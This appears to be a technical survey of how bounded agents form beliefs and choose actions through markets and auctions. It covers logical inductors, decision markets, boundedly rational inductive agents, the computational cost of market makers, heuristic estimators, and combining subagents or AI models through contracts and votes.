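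Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 each day. One trader owns most of the money in the market and bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. The agent goes by the resulting prices and takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 are right, and the market refunds its bets about the $10 because the agent did not take it. The trader has lost nothing, so it can make the same bets the next day. Traders who bet that the $10 is worth $10 also get refunds, so they never become rich enough to correct the price.

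Some logical inductors behave in this way. They still meet the criterion, since no trader can exploit a wrong price if every bet against it is refunded. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) credits Scott Garrabrant with pointing out that maximising expected reward under a logical inductor's probabilities fails because of such problems.

Keeping the bets open instead of refunding them doesn't help, because something must then determine what the untaken action would have paid. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* shows this with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts $10 in a large box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a small box containing $1. Agents who take only the large box get $10, and agents who take both get $1. Suppose the dominant belief in the market is that taking both boxes always adds $1 to the contents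 of the large box. If the agent takes only the large box and finds $10, the market price implies that taking both would have paid $11. A trader who correctly bet that taking both pays $1 has probably lost that money for good.

### Decision markets

Markets between people have the same difficulty. Hanson, who designed the LMSR, first posted the idea of a *decision market* in April 1996 (*My Best Idea*, 2026). In such a market, traders bet separately on what the outcome will be if the decision maker takes each action. The decision maker compares the prices, picks an action, and cancels the bets on all the others.

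*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who uses a decision market to choose which of two developers to hire. The prices give developer A a 60% chance of finishing the project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing for correcting A's price. The expert can instead push B's price below 70%, so that the manager hires A. The market then cancels the false bets against B because B wasn't hired. If the market uses an LMSR market maker with b = 100, the expert can expect to make $2.16 from raising A's price to 70%.

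Chen and colleagues prove that a payment scheme can make honesty the single best report if and only if every action always has some chance of being taken. The condition is necessary because two experts who disagree only about an action with no chance of being taken expect the same payment from any given report, so no scheme can make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report.

For the "if" part, they divide each payment by the probability of the action. If the manager hires A with probability 1%, payments for predictions about A are 100 times as large. An expert who corrects A's price from 60% to 70% then still expects $2.16 (1% of $216), and can't raise this by changing whom the manager hires. But rare actions expose the manager to large losses. If the market starts at 50 cents, an action with probability 1% raises the manager's largest possible loss from $69.31 to $6,931.

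Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, avoids randomising by making two or more experts compete. A single expert can gain by lying, even with no stake in the decision. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and the expert wants a low log loss. If the expert reports honestly, the decision maker takes the first action, and the expert's expected loss is 0.693. If the expert claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker takes the second, whose outcome is more predictable, and the expected loss falls to 0.562.

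Hudson's mechanism pays each expert the difference between its own score and the average of the others' scores. A change of action changes every honest expert's score by the same amount, so none gains by causing it. A decision maker who judges each action by its most favourable prediction chooses the best action in every equilibrium. This is compatible with the theorem of Chen and colleagues because the experts need not be honest about the actions that are not chosen. However, Hudson's main proofs assume that every expert knows the true probabilities, which limited reasoners do not.

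Prices can also mislead when the decision maker may well take the action. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight (2025) imagines a market on two coins, where the organiser will toss only the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A share in B can still be worth more than a share in A, because the buyer gets $1 if other traders discover that B always lands heads, and a refund if they discover that it always lands tails and its price falls.

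Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, replies that this bias occurs only if information arrives after the price forms and before the decision. He argues that announcing the time of the decision just beforehand, and letting people with inside information trade, would largely prevent it. That seems right for the coins, but it doesn't solve the problem with the $10, because no new information about the $10 ever arrives.

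### For and against compulsory randomising

If the agent in the first example takes each sum at random at least 1% of the time, some bets about the $10 settle. The trader that bet against the $10 loses money, and the agent learns to take the $10 about 99% of the time. Randomising also protects an agent from opponents who can predict a deterministic program. Computers can randomise easily, though Oesterheld and colleagues concede that an opponent could predict a program's random choices if it knew the exact state of the machine and all its inputs.

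The most obvious objection is that some actions are too dangerous to try even once. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* notes that an agent with a button that destroys the world would eventually press it. The essay favors an agent that experiments only when the information seems worth the risk, but such an agent has weaker guarantees of learning unless it knows none of its actions is catastrophic. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they act.

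Random trials can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose the agent gets the $5 or $10 it takes, plus $100 times the market's probability that it would take the $5. An agent that reliably takes the $5 gets $105. But the market can't predict which days will have random trials, so the bonus on those days is the same whatever the agent does. Taking the $10 therefore earns $5 more in every comparison, and the agent learns to take it and loses nearly all of the bonus.

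Minimising regret is a flawed goal for the same reason. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent picks the first of two options with probability p. The first option pays 0.25 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. Always picking the first option earns 0.75 per round, but its regret is 0.25 because the second would have paid 1. Always picking the second earns only 0.25 per round but has no regret. A method that minimises regret therefore learns to pick the second option and earns a third of what it could.

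### Rules that promise a reward

Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces a finite set of options in each round, picks one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. They do not define what reward the agent would have received from the other options.

The agent considers a list of decision rules, which the paper calls hypotheses. In each round, a rule recommends one option and promises a reward for taking it. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies experts who give advice in the same form, as a recommendation and a prediction of its outcome. This form is useful because the agent finds out whether the prediction was right whenever it follows the advice.

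The agent also states an estimate of the reward it will get. It is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* (BRIA) if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** The average of estimate minus reward over the first T rounds must not stay above zero. For any positive margin, it must eventually fall below that margin for good.
- **Coverage.** The agent *rejects* a rule whenever the rule promises more than the agent's estimate. If it rejects a rule infinitely often, it must also have tested the rule by taking the options it recommended. The rule's record, which is the sum of reward minus promise over those tests, must go to minus infinity as the rejections continue.

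Each condition is easy to meet alone. An agent can avoid rejecting any rule by always estimating 1, but it then overestimates unless it nearly always gets the maximum reward. If it always estimates 0 instead, it never overestimates, but it rejects every rule that promises more than 0, including rules that deliver what they promise. To meet both conditions, the agent has to earn about as much as the reliable rules promise.

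The promises are necessary because average rewards can mislead. Suppose each option is a number that the agent receives. One rule always picks the largest number, and a second picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one. If the agent tests the first rule on the options 0.3 and 0.4, and the second on 0.6 and 0.9, the first earns only 0.4 and the second earns 0.6. With promises, the order of the tests doesn't matter. When the options are 0.6 and 0.9, the first rule promises 0.9 and would keep that promise, so the agent can't go on rejecting it.

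### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each rule has an account of virtual money, which starts at zero, and bids the smaller of its promise and its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every rule then gets an allowance, which for rule i in round n can be 1/(n i²).

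Suppose three options always pay 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8. Rule 1 recommends the first and promises 0.6. Rule 2 recommends the second and promises 0.9, which is far too much. Rule 3 recommends the third and promises 0.8. At the start of round 10, the rules have 0.70, 1.00 and 0.59.

| Round | Bids of rules 1, 2 and 3 | Winner | Reward | Wealth after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.600, 0.900, 0.590 | Rule 2 | 0.2 | 0.800, 0.325, 0.601 |
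| 11 | 0.600, 0.325, 0.601 | Rule 3 | 0.8 | 0.891, 0.348, 0.810 |
| 12 | 0.600, 0.348, 0.800 | Rule 3 | 0.8 | 0.974, 0.369, 0.819 |
| 13 | 0.600, 0.369, 0.800 | Rule 3 | 0.8 | 1.051, 0.388, 0.828 |

Rule 2 pays 0.9 for a reward of 0.2 and can no longer afford to win. Rule 3 gives the best advice but has too little money to win until its allowance in round 10 puts it just ahead of rule 1. It makes a profit of 0.2 in round 11, and from round 12 it bids exactly the reward it delivers.

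The bad rule's allowances add up slowly until, in round 71, it can bid more than 0.8. It wins, loses most of its money again, and has to wait until about round 780 to win another auction. Each win comes at a round number about 11 times the previous one, so these mistakes become very rare but never stop.

The total of all allowances must stay small relative to the number of rounds, but each rule's own allowances must add up without limit over time. A rule that wins an auction never pays more than it has, so no account goes below zero. The agent's total overestimation therefore can't exceed the total of all allowances. With the formula above, that total is at most 12.3 after 1,000 rounds and 23.7 after a million, which is negligible per round.

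The endless allowance also ensures that the agent tests the rules it rejects. If a rule stopped winning, its allowances would eventually bring its wealth above 1. It could then always bid its full promise, and it would win the next time it promised more than the agent's estimate. So a rule that the agent rejects infinitely often must also win infinitely often. Each time the agent rejects it, the rule must have less money than it promises. Since the total it receives in allowances grows without limit, the total it loses on tests must also grow without limit.

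The list of rules can be infinite, because the agent can add them one at a time, as the logical induction algorithm does with its traders.

### Remote digits and an adversarial offer

Suppose that in round t the agent must choose between a sure amount x and a payoff equal to the binary digit of pi at position 2<sup>t</sup>. Under a decision theory that assumes logical omniscience, the only advice is to calculate the digit and take it if it is 1. For large t no agent can do that in time, so the sensible policy is to take the digit if x is below 0.5 and x if it is above 0.5.

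A BRIA learns this policy by testing whether rules deliver the rewards they promise. One rule always recommends the sure amount and promises x. Because it always delivers this reward, the agent can reject it only finitely often, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another rule recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this rule yield 0.5 on average, so the rule's record improves by about 0.01 per test and the agent must eventually stop rejecting it too. The same holds for any promise below 0.5, so in the limit the estimate is at least the larger of 0.5 and x.

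The condition on overestimation then requires the agent to earn that much. If x alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent must average at least 0.55. Always taking the sure amount would average 0.45, and always taking the digit would average 0.5. Only the sensible policy achieves that, so the agent must follow it in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

The *Simplified Adversarial Offer* is a choice between a sure 0.5 and a second option that pays 1 if the agent's own program would choose the sure 0.5 here, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that picks the better option runs into a contradiction. If it knows that it will take the 0.5, the second option is worth 1, so it should take that instead. If it knows that it will take the second option, that option is worth nothing, so it should take the 0.5. A deterministic agent that always takes the 0.5 has a regret of 0.5 in every round.

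One rule recommends the sure 0.5 and promises 0.5. Because that promise is always met, a BRIA must come to earn at least 0.5 on average, which it can do only by taking the sure option almost always. Another rule may keep promising 1 for the second option, but it gets 0 every time the agent tests it, so its record falls by 1 per test and the agent may go on rejecting it. The agent does not judge the rule by what the second option would have paid on the other days.

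### What the theorems guarantee

Both examples are instances of general theorems about agents that consider every rule within a given limit on computing time. If an efficient program can pick out an option in each round and compute a reward that the option is guaranteed to give, then in the long run the agent's average reward is at least the average of those guaranteed rewards. So a BRIA doesn't keep losing money to Dutch books if it can decline the bets. It also learns to take only the large box in Newcomb's problem, since that reliably pays more.

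The second theorem covers options whose payoffs are pseudorandom with known averages. In the long run, the agent earns at least those averages. The payoffs must look random to anything with the agent's computing power, not just to the rules it considers, because the agent chooses when to test those rules. An agent that could predict the digits of pi might test the digit rule only when the digit was 0.

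The agent must have more computing power than the rules it considers. Otherwise, a rule could run the agent's own program, recommend an option the agent is not about to take, and promise 1. The agent would reject this rule whenever its estimate was below 1, but could never test it, because the rule always recommends something else. This violates coverage if the agent faces at least two options and estimates less than 1 infinitely often. A logical inductor needs more computing power than its traders for a similar reason. The extra time can be small, however. If every rule runs in time proportional to g(t), the auction can run in g(t) times a factor that grows arbitrarily slowly.

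These guarantees are weaker than those for a logical inductor's prices in one important way. Oesterheld explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023) that a market can test an unproven trader by giving it so little money that its bets hardly move the price. An agent can't test advice to exercise more by following a small fraction of it, and has to take the advice to learn whether it works.

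A BRIA therefore converges only in frequency. If it is asked every day for the most it would pay for a $1 bet on a fair coin, it will eventually give the same answer almost every day, but it will also give every other possible answer infinitely often. The objection about the dangerous button also still applies. If some rule on the list keeps promising a reward of 1 for pressing the button, and the agent keeps expecting less, the agent has to test that rule by pressing it, even though the theory doesn't require it to explore at random.

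### When two such agents play a game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect. Methods that minimise regret also learn to defect.

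Two BRIAs can learn to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, game theorists' term for a result showing that very many outcomes are possible. Here each player can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting. The theorem is that for any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than 0.2 on average, some pair of BRIAs will end up playing a mixture as close to it as desired. Conversely, two BRIAs that consider at least the simplest rules will each average at least 0.2 in the long run.

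The proof depends heavily on how the rules are tested. Both agents estimate 0.4 and cooperate in most rounds. In a small fraction of rounds, one agent tests all the rules that promise more than 0.4 for a given action, while the other chooses the response that gives that action its lowest payoff. So whenever the agent tests a rule that recommends defecting and promises 1, the other agent also defects and the rule gets 0.2. The rule's record falls by 0.8 each time, and the agent may reject it, although defecting in an ordinary round would have yielded 1.

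In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld argued that an agent playing against an exact copy of itself will learn to cooperate, because a defecting rule that wins one auction also wins the other. But if rules can base their choices on information the other agent doesn't have, such as the colour of one pixel in a camera image, a rule can defect while the other agent cooperates, and cooperation breaks down. In Oesterheld's experiments with fairly simple rules, the agents generally learned to defect. The theorem also permits outcomes that are barely better than mutual defection, so the BRIA criterion alone is little help in predicting how a game between two such agents will end.

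### Only the present round counts

The theory covers only the reward of the current round. A BRIA learns to take whatever gives the highest reward now, even if that ruins its later options, so when it cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is not doing so to avoid retaliation. If a task has separate episodes, the agent can treat a plan for a whole episode as a single choice. For a task that never restarts, Oesterheld suggested in the interview that rules could promise the total of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less, and be paid gradually, though he had not worked out the details. One complication is that a rule with a good plan for the next 100 steps must bid less than the plan is worth, because a bad rule may win an auction halfway through and spoil it.

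A different kind of planning problem remains even when rounds are separate. Suppose the agent sees a coin toss and then takes $5 or $10. If the coin lands heads, it also gets $100 if a reliable predictor thinks it would have taken the $5 on tails. An agent that takes the $5 on tails and the $10 on heads averages $57.50. But when the coin lands tails, a rule that recommends the $10 and promises $10 always keeps its promise, and a rule that recommends the $5 can outbid it only by promising more than the agent will receive. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 every time, and it averages $10. An agent that maximises expected reward with a logical inductor and random trials does no better, since it also decides only after seeing the coin.

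## How much computation the market needs and how fast it learns

The theorems about logical inductors describe prices after enough days have passed, and the algorithm does an enormous amount of computation each day. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" and say they don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's method, which is also impractical, though many practical methods for combining predictors use its basic idea.

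### No computable deadline

Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for the running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractional prices. They expect a trade-off between the work a market does each day and the number of days it needs, but they do not quantify it. In an extreme case, a market could announce on day n the prices that the original algorithm reaches on day 2<sup>n</sup>. It would converge in far fewer days, but each day would take far longer.

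Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every logical inductor whose axioms can describe computer programs, no program can always tell how long to wait for the price of a provable statement to settle near $1. Such a program would take any provable statement and any margin, such as 5 cents, and name a day after which the price always stays within that margin of $1. A computer could use it to determine whether any given statement has a proof, which is known to be impossible in general. The computer would look for a proof and, at the same time, for a day after the named one on which the price is below the margin. If the statement has a proof, the computer eventually finds it. If not, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below $1, so for a small enough margin the computer eventually finds such a day, which rules out a proof.

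The argument that limits each trader's gains also limits the number of days on which the market can underprice a proven theorem by a given amount. Suppose the theorem-prover has published a theorem, and trader 10 buys a share in it whenever the price is 95 cents or less. The trader can't lose, so the copy with a budget of $1 trades freely, and its gains must stay below 3 × 2<sup>11</sup>, or $6,144. It makes at least 5 cents per share, so the price can be that low on at most about 123,000 days. For trader 100, the same calculation allows about 10<sup>32</sup> days. The bound doesn't limit when those days occur, so it doesn't give a date after which the price must stay above 95 cents.

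### The cost of listing every program

A market can learn from very little data and still need an impossible amount of computation. If a predictor's shortest program is 100 bits long, the predictor starts with a share of 2<sup>−100</sup> in the universal mixture. By the regret bound, the mixture's total log loss then exceeds the predictor's by at most 100 ln 2, or about 69, which is the loss from answering 50% to 100 yes-or-no questions. Over 10,000 questions, the excess is an average of at most 0.007 per question.

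But a market that finds this predictor by enumeration has to run about 2<sup>100</sup> programs (roughly 10<sup>30</sup>). A computer that could run 10<sup>18</sup> of them per second would need about 40,000 years to make one forecast.

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues does even worse, because it weights traders by their position in the list rather than by their length. If it lists programs from shortest to longest, a 100-bit program is at around position 10<sup>30</sup> and joins the market on about day 10<sup>30</sup>, with a weight of 2 to the power of −10<sup>30</sup>. Weights that shrink more slowly would not make the program join any sooner.

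With exponential weights, too, the computation needed grows much faster than the data needed as experts are added. Chen and Vaughan's bound on the regret over 10,000 rounds rises only from 303 to 1,665 when the number of experts goes from 10 to 2<sup>100</sup>, but the algorithm has to update a separate weight for every expert. The auction that produces a boundedly rational inductive agent also has this problem. Its running time can grow only slightly faster than that of its rules, but only if it adds rules very slowly, so a 100-bit rule may not be added for a very long time.

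### The cost of finding prices

Even with a short list of traders, the market has to find its prices. A weighted average is enough in a Kelly market, and a binary search is enough for a single statement, but the brute-force search for many statements is far slower. If the market maker considered only whole-cent prices, 20 statements would have about 10<sup>40</sup> possible price lists.

The market maker can avoid part of this work by treating the statements separately and adding up the larger of the two possible gains on each. It can do this because its test includes illogical assignments of "true" and "false". This takes 20 small calculations per list instead of about a million, but the main obstacle is the number of lists.

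A cleverer search can't remove this obstacle in every case unless it also solves the famously hard problem of finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous rule. Take any continuous rule that turns one list of prices into another, and a trader whose demand for each statement is the new price minus the current one. If the trader buys d shares of a statement, the current price is at most 1 − d dollars, because the new price can't exceed $1. The trader therefore gains at least d² dollars if the statement is true. Similarly, if the trader sells d shares, it gains at least d² dollars if the statement is false. On day 20, the market maker allows a total gain of at most 2<sup>−20</sup> dollars, so each current price must be within about a tenth of a cent of the rule's new price. The current prices are therefore an approximate fixed point of the rule.

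In 1994 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou showed that finding such points is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, which also includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. A market maker that could quickly handle every trader of this kind could therefore also find equilibria quickly. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary traders may be much easier to handle. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested choosing a limited subject, admitting only traders that run in constant or linear time, and finding roughly stable prices with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent. In 2016 they left open the empirical question of whether such a market would learn logical patterns well.

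### The cost of keeping related prices consistent

Unlike a logical inductor, an LMSR market maker keeps its prices consistent at all times. If it takes bets on 50 separate yes-or-no events and their combinations, its price formula sums over 2<sup>50</sup> (about 10<sup>15</sup>) outcomes.

Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that pricing is *#P-hard*, even if every bet has the form "A or B", where A and B are events or their negations. A fast general pricing method would therefore give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Such a method is unlikely to exist, because counting solutions can be much harder than finding one.

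An example with two events, A and B, shows how a trader can use prices to count outcomes. At the start, the four possible outcomes have equal weight, so a share in "A or B" costs 75 cents. If a trader buys b ln 4 shares, the weight of each of the three outcomes that satisfy "A or B" rises from 1 to 4. The total weight is then 13 and the price is 12/13, or 92.3 cents. Dividing 13 by 4 and rounding down gives 3, the number of outcomes that satisfy the condition. With many events and conditions, the trader buys enough shares in each condition that a single outcome satisfying all of them outweighs all the outcomes that fail at least one, combined. The trader can then use the prices during these purchases to calculate how many outcomes satisfy every condition.

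Chen and colleagues found the same difficulty in betting on the order of finish in a horse race, even if all bets have the form "horse A finishes third" or all have the form "horse A beats horse B". For bets on a horse's position, an auctioneer who only matches willing traders can do it in polynomial time, and the difficulty comes from the market maker's promise to quote a consistent price for every bet at any time.

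Structure can make the problem manageable. Earlier work showed that an LMSR market maker can efficiently price bets on how far a team will advance in a knockout tournament. For horse races, Chen and colleagues propose an approximation that stores a table with one number for each horse in each finishing position. After each trade, it adjusts the affected entries and rescales the rows and columns until each adds to 1. With 20 horses, it tracks 400 numbers instead of weights for 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible rankings. The market maker's loss is still bounded.

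The logical induction algorithm avoids the counting problem, but enforcing its traders' budgets takes a lot of computation. The algorithm must determine whether a trader has lost too much in any world consistent with the published theorems. This includes deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, which is NP-complete.

### What traders with one bit each can compute

A market with few traders and a single share takes little computation to run, but it may fail to combine what the traders know. In *Computation in a Distributed Information Market*, Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues (2005) studied n traders who each know one bit. The traders start from the same prior and trade a share that pays $1 if a given function of all the bits equals 1. In each round, every trader bids the payoff it expects, the market announces the average bid as the price, and the traders update their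 beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Suppose two traders each hold one bit, all four combinations are equally likely, and the share pays $1 if at least one bit is 1. A trader with a 1 bids $1, and a trader with a 0 bids 50 cents. If the price is 75 cents, the trader with the 0 can infer that the other has a 1, and the next price is $1. Now suppose the share pays $1 only if exactly one bit is 1. Both traders bid 50 cents whatever they hold, so the price stays at 50 cents forever and neither can learn the other's bit from it, even though the two bits together determine the payoff.

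Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that the price reaches the right value under every prior if and only if the function is a *weighted threshold function*. Such a function assigns a fixed weight to each bit and equals 1 when the weights of the bits that are 1 add up to at least 1. "At least one", "all" and "more than half" are threshold functions, but "an odd number" is not. For every function outside this class, there is a prior under which the price stays at 50 cents.

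The failure can depend on the exact probabilities of the bits. If each of the two bits is independently 1 with probability 0.6, a trader with a 1 bids 40 cents for the "exactly one" share and a trader with a 0 bids 60 cents. The first price then reveals how many bits are 1, so the second price is correct.

For threshold functions, a market with n traders needs at most n rounds. Each trader has only two possible bids in a round, so everyone can derive a linear equation in the unknown bits from the price, and every informative equation removes at least one dimension of uncertainty. Some cases take at least n/2 rounds. Feigenbaum and colleagues give an example in which the traders hold the digits of two binary numbers, and the share pays if adding the numbers produces a final carry. They choose the prior so that, in the worst case, each round reveals information about only one pair of digits.

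These bounds are much more useful than any known for logical inductors, but they cover only the number of rounds. Each trader may have to apply Bayes' rule to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations of bits, and the model assumes that traders bid honestly and read prices with unlimited precision. In theory, prices could reveal all the traders' information if the market offered enough different shares, but it would generally need exponentially many.

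### Estimates from arguments instead of track records

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a rival model of limited reasoning. A *heuristic estimator* is an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It resembles a program that checks proofs, except that it gives an estimate even when the arguments prove nothing. It doesn't search for arguments, so whoever supplies them must do the work of finding them.

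The default is to treat two things as independent until an argument connects them. For example, if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" each have a probability of about 1/ln N and are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The expected number of pairs grows without limit as N increases, so the argument gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many.

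Christiano and colleagues object that a logical inductor would not raise its price for the twin prime conjecture on noticing a heuristic argument for it, because it would trust such arguments only after seeing them make good predictions. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the difference between inductive and deductive reasoning. The objection is fair, though it concerns how fast the inductor learns more than what it eventually concludes. Its list of traders can include some that use heuristic arguments, but they gain influence only by trading profitably, and they may be very far down the list.

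Heuristic estimators also fail some of the requirements that Garrabrant and colleagues set for a good reasoner. They violate non-dogmatism, for example, because the presumption of independence assigns probability 1 to the twin prime conjecture without a proof. It also assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, until someone points out that one of the two is always even. And it implies that a³ + b³ = c³ almost surely has a solution in positive whole numbers, which is false.

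Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities cover only chance, not the risk of having missed a connection, and that the estimates need not be calibrated. Valid arguments can also mislead, and someone who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, and their sum is −1. The default estimate of the sum is 0, but a proof that one particular number is +1 moves the estimate to 1, further from the truth.

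The greatest weakness of the approach is that nobody has yet built a satisfactory estimator. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six desirable properties, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and knew of no estimator with all six. The 2024 paper adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For instance, it should estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120 as 90, or 4.5 per digit. A proof that the digit for 101 is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5, but before seeing the proof the estimator should not expect its estimate to rise or fall.

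Christiano and colleagues tried to make this precise by requiring that errors average out over a set of similar problems. For one kind of problem, they proved that computing an estimator of the simplest suitable form is #P-hard. They also tried to estimate the permanent of a matrix, which also makes it hard to price bets on a horse's finishing position. Their estimator met the requirement but sometimes gave negative estimates for matrices whose permanent is clearly positive, and they concluded that this approach is unlikely to succeed.

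## Combining AI models and subagents through a market

The traders in a logical inductor all have the same goal, which is to make money. Theories of *subagents* describe a mind as a group whose members also have different goals, as when one part of a person wants to save money and another wants to eat well. The same market mechanisms might also combine separate AI models, which differ in what they know and possibly in their goals.

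### Vetoes and contracts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth found a gap in the common argument that an agent nobody can exploit must act as if it were maximising a utility function, which gives every outcome a single score. Suppose someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but won't swap either for anchovy, or anchovy for either. This person never trades in a circle, so nobody can drain their money. But if refusing to swap means that two toppings have the same score, then pepperoni and mushroom both score the same as anchovy, so pepperoni can't score higher than mushroom.

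Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) explains such preferences as those of a committee in which every member has a veto. If there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no cycles, some committee of utility maximisers fits them. The table shows the scores of a two-member committee that behaves like the pizza eater.

| | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
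| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both members gain from swapping mushroom for pepperoni. The first vetoes any swap to anchovy, and the second vetoes any swap away from it.

Wentworth argued that a market is a committee of this kind, because no trader accepts a trade that leaves it worse off. The market generally has no utility function, since what it buys depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. For example, if one trader spends its winnings on books and another spends them on travel, the market buys mostly books after the first has a run of luck and mostly travel after the second does, even at the same prices.

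*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), a sequel Wentworth co-wrote, withdraws part of this conclusion. Outsiders can't exploit the pizza committee, but the committee misses gains its members could get from a contract. Suppose that on ten evenings they have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, and on ten others they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. With vetoes, they eat ten mushroom and ten anchovy pizzas. If each member gives up the veto that blocks one of these swaps, they eat ten anchovy and ten pepperoni instead. The first member's total rises from 30 to 40, and the second's from 40 to 50.

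If the chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni comes up twice as often, the second member gains nothing by always allowing it. The members can fix this with a randomized contract under which the second member allows the swap only half the time. The amount of anchovy then stays the same on average, pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom, and both members gain 10 points again. Whenever preferences have a gap like the one around anchovy, a contract like this can improve on them. The members therefore have reason to keep making contracts until the group has a single utility function.

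*Why Not Subagents?* presents this as an informal argument and lists several weaknesses. If the members disagree about how often each offer will come, they may not find a contract that both consider fair, although they could bet on their disagreement. The argument also assumes that they ignore the future while trading but plan for it when they sign the contract. Enforcement is a further difficulty, because when the offer of anchovy arrives, the first member would do better to break the contract and veto it. A programmer can build the contract into a single agent, but independent AI models would need an outside authority to enforce it. So subagents may remain separate simply because they can't make binding agreements.

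### Pooling beliefs and pooling goals

There is good reason for a market to give some beliefs more weight than others, because outcomes reward accuracy. This reason doesn't apply to goals. If one trader likes books, another likes travel, and the first has 70% of the money, then it controls 70% of the spending. That share reflects only its bargaining power, since no outcome can show that books are better than travel.

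The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if a group wants to act as a single utility maximiser and respect preferences that all its members share, it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. This rule can divide goods awkwardly. Suppose two members each value every slice of a cake equally. If one has a slightly larger weight, that member gets the whole cake. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent between all divisions, including giving the whole cake to one member. The weighted sum cannot express a preference for fair shares, and each member has a reason to exaggerate how much it wants the cake.

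Beliefs can also affect whose goals a shared system serves. In 2017 Andrew Critch, one of the researchers behind *Logical Induction*, studied how two parties with different beliefs and goals should share control of one machine. Critch found that if no other agreement would be better for both, the weight the machine gives each party's goals must be multiplied over time by the probability that party gave to what the machine observed. Kelly bettors' wealth changes by the same rule. If two parties start with equal weights and give an event probabilities of 80% and 20%, the first party's goals have four times the weight of the second's once the event happens. Both accept this in advance because each expects its own forecasts to be right. But the better forecaster's goals come to dominate, which a designer who cares which goals the machine serves may not want.

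A subagent's goals can also distort prices. Suppose a subagent believes that an event has a 50% chance, but the whole agent will do what the subagent wants only if the price is 80 cents. With the LMSR market maker from earlier examples (b = 100), raising the price from 50 to 80 cents costs the subagent $22.31 on average. If the subagent values the action at more than $22.31, it will raise the price, which will then no longer reflect anyone's belief. The theory of logical inductors avoids this problem because it evaluates traders only by their gains.

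One response is to use a separate mechanism for each task: a market to form beliefs, an auction like that of a boundedly rational inductive agent to choose actions, and a vote to set goals. In a *random-ballot* vote, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose two members each get 1 from their own favourite, nothing from the other's favourite, and 0.7 from a compromise. If they vote for their favourites, each can expect 0.5, so both do better by agreeing to vote for the compromise. However, a member can start with an extreme demand to win larger concessions. The designer must also decide who gets a vote, which forecasting data cannot determine.

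### Earlier learning systems built as markets

Machine-learning researchers have built systems of this kind since the 1990s. In Eric Baum's Hayek machine, simple rules bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, collects any reward, and then sells control to the next winner. If finishing a task pays $1, a rule that can finish it might bid 95 cents. The previous rule receives the 95 cents, so it can afford to bid nearly that much to set up the final step. Payments therefore reward early steps that lead to a reward only later, which the auction for a boundedly rational inductive agent does not do. In 2000 Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported that such a system, starting from random programs, had learned to solve almost all of their block-stacking puzzles with 200 blocks, while rival methods could handle at most eight blocks.

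Michael Chang and colleagues used auctions for reinforcement learning in 2020. Bidders compete for control, and the winner pays the second-highest bid, so it has no reason to bid less than control is worth to it. Every bidder also has a duplicate, which makes the two highest bids equal, so the seller receives the full value of the situation it has created.

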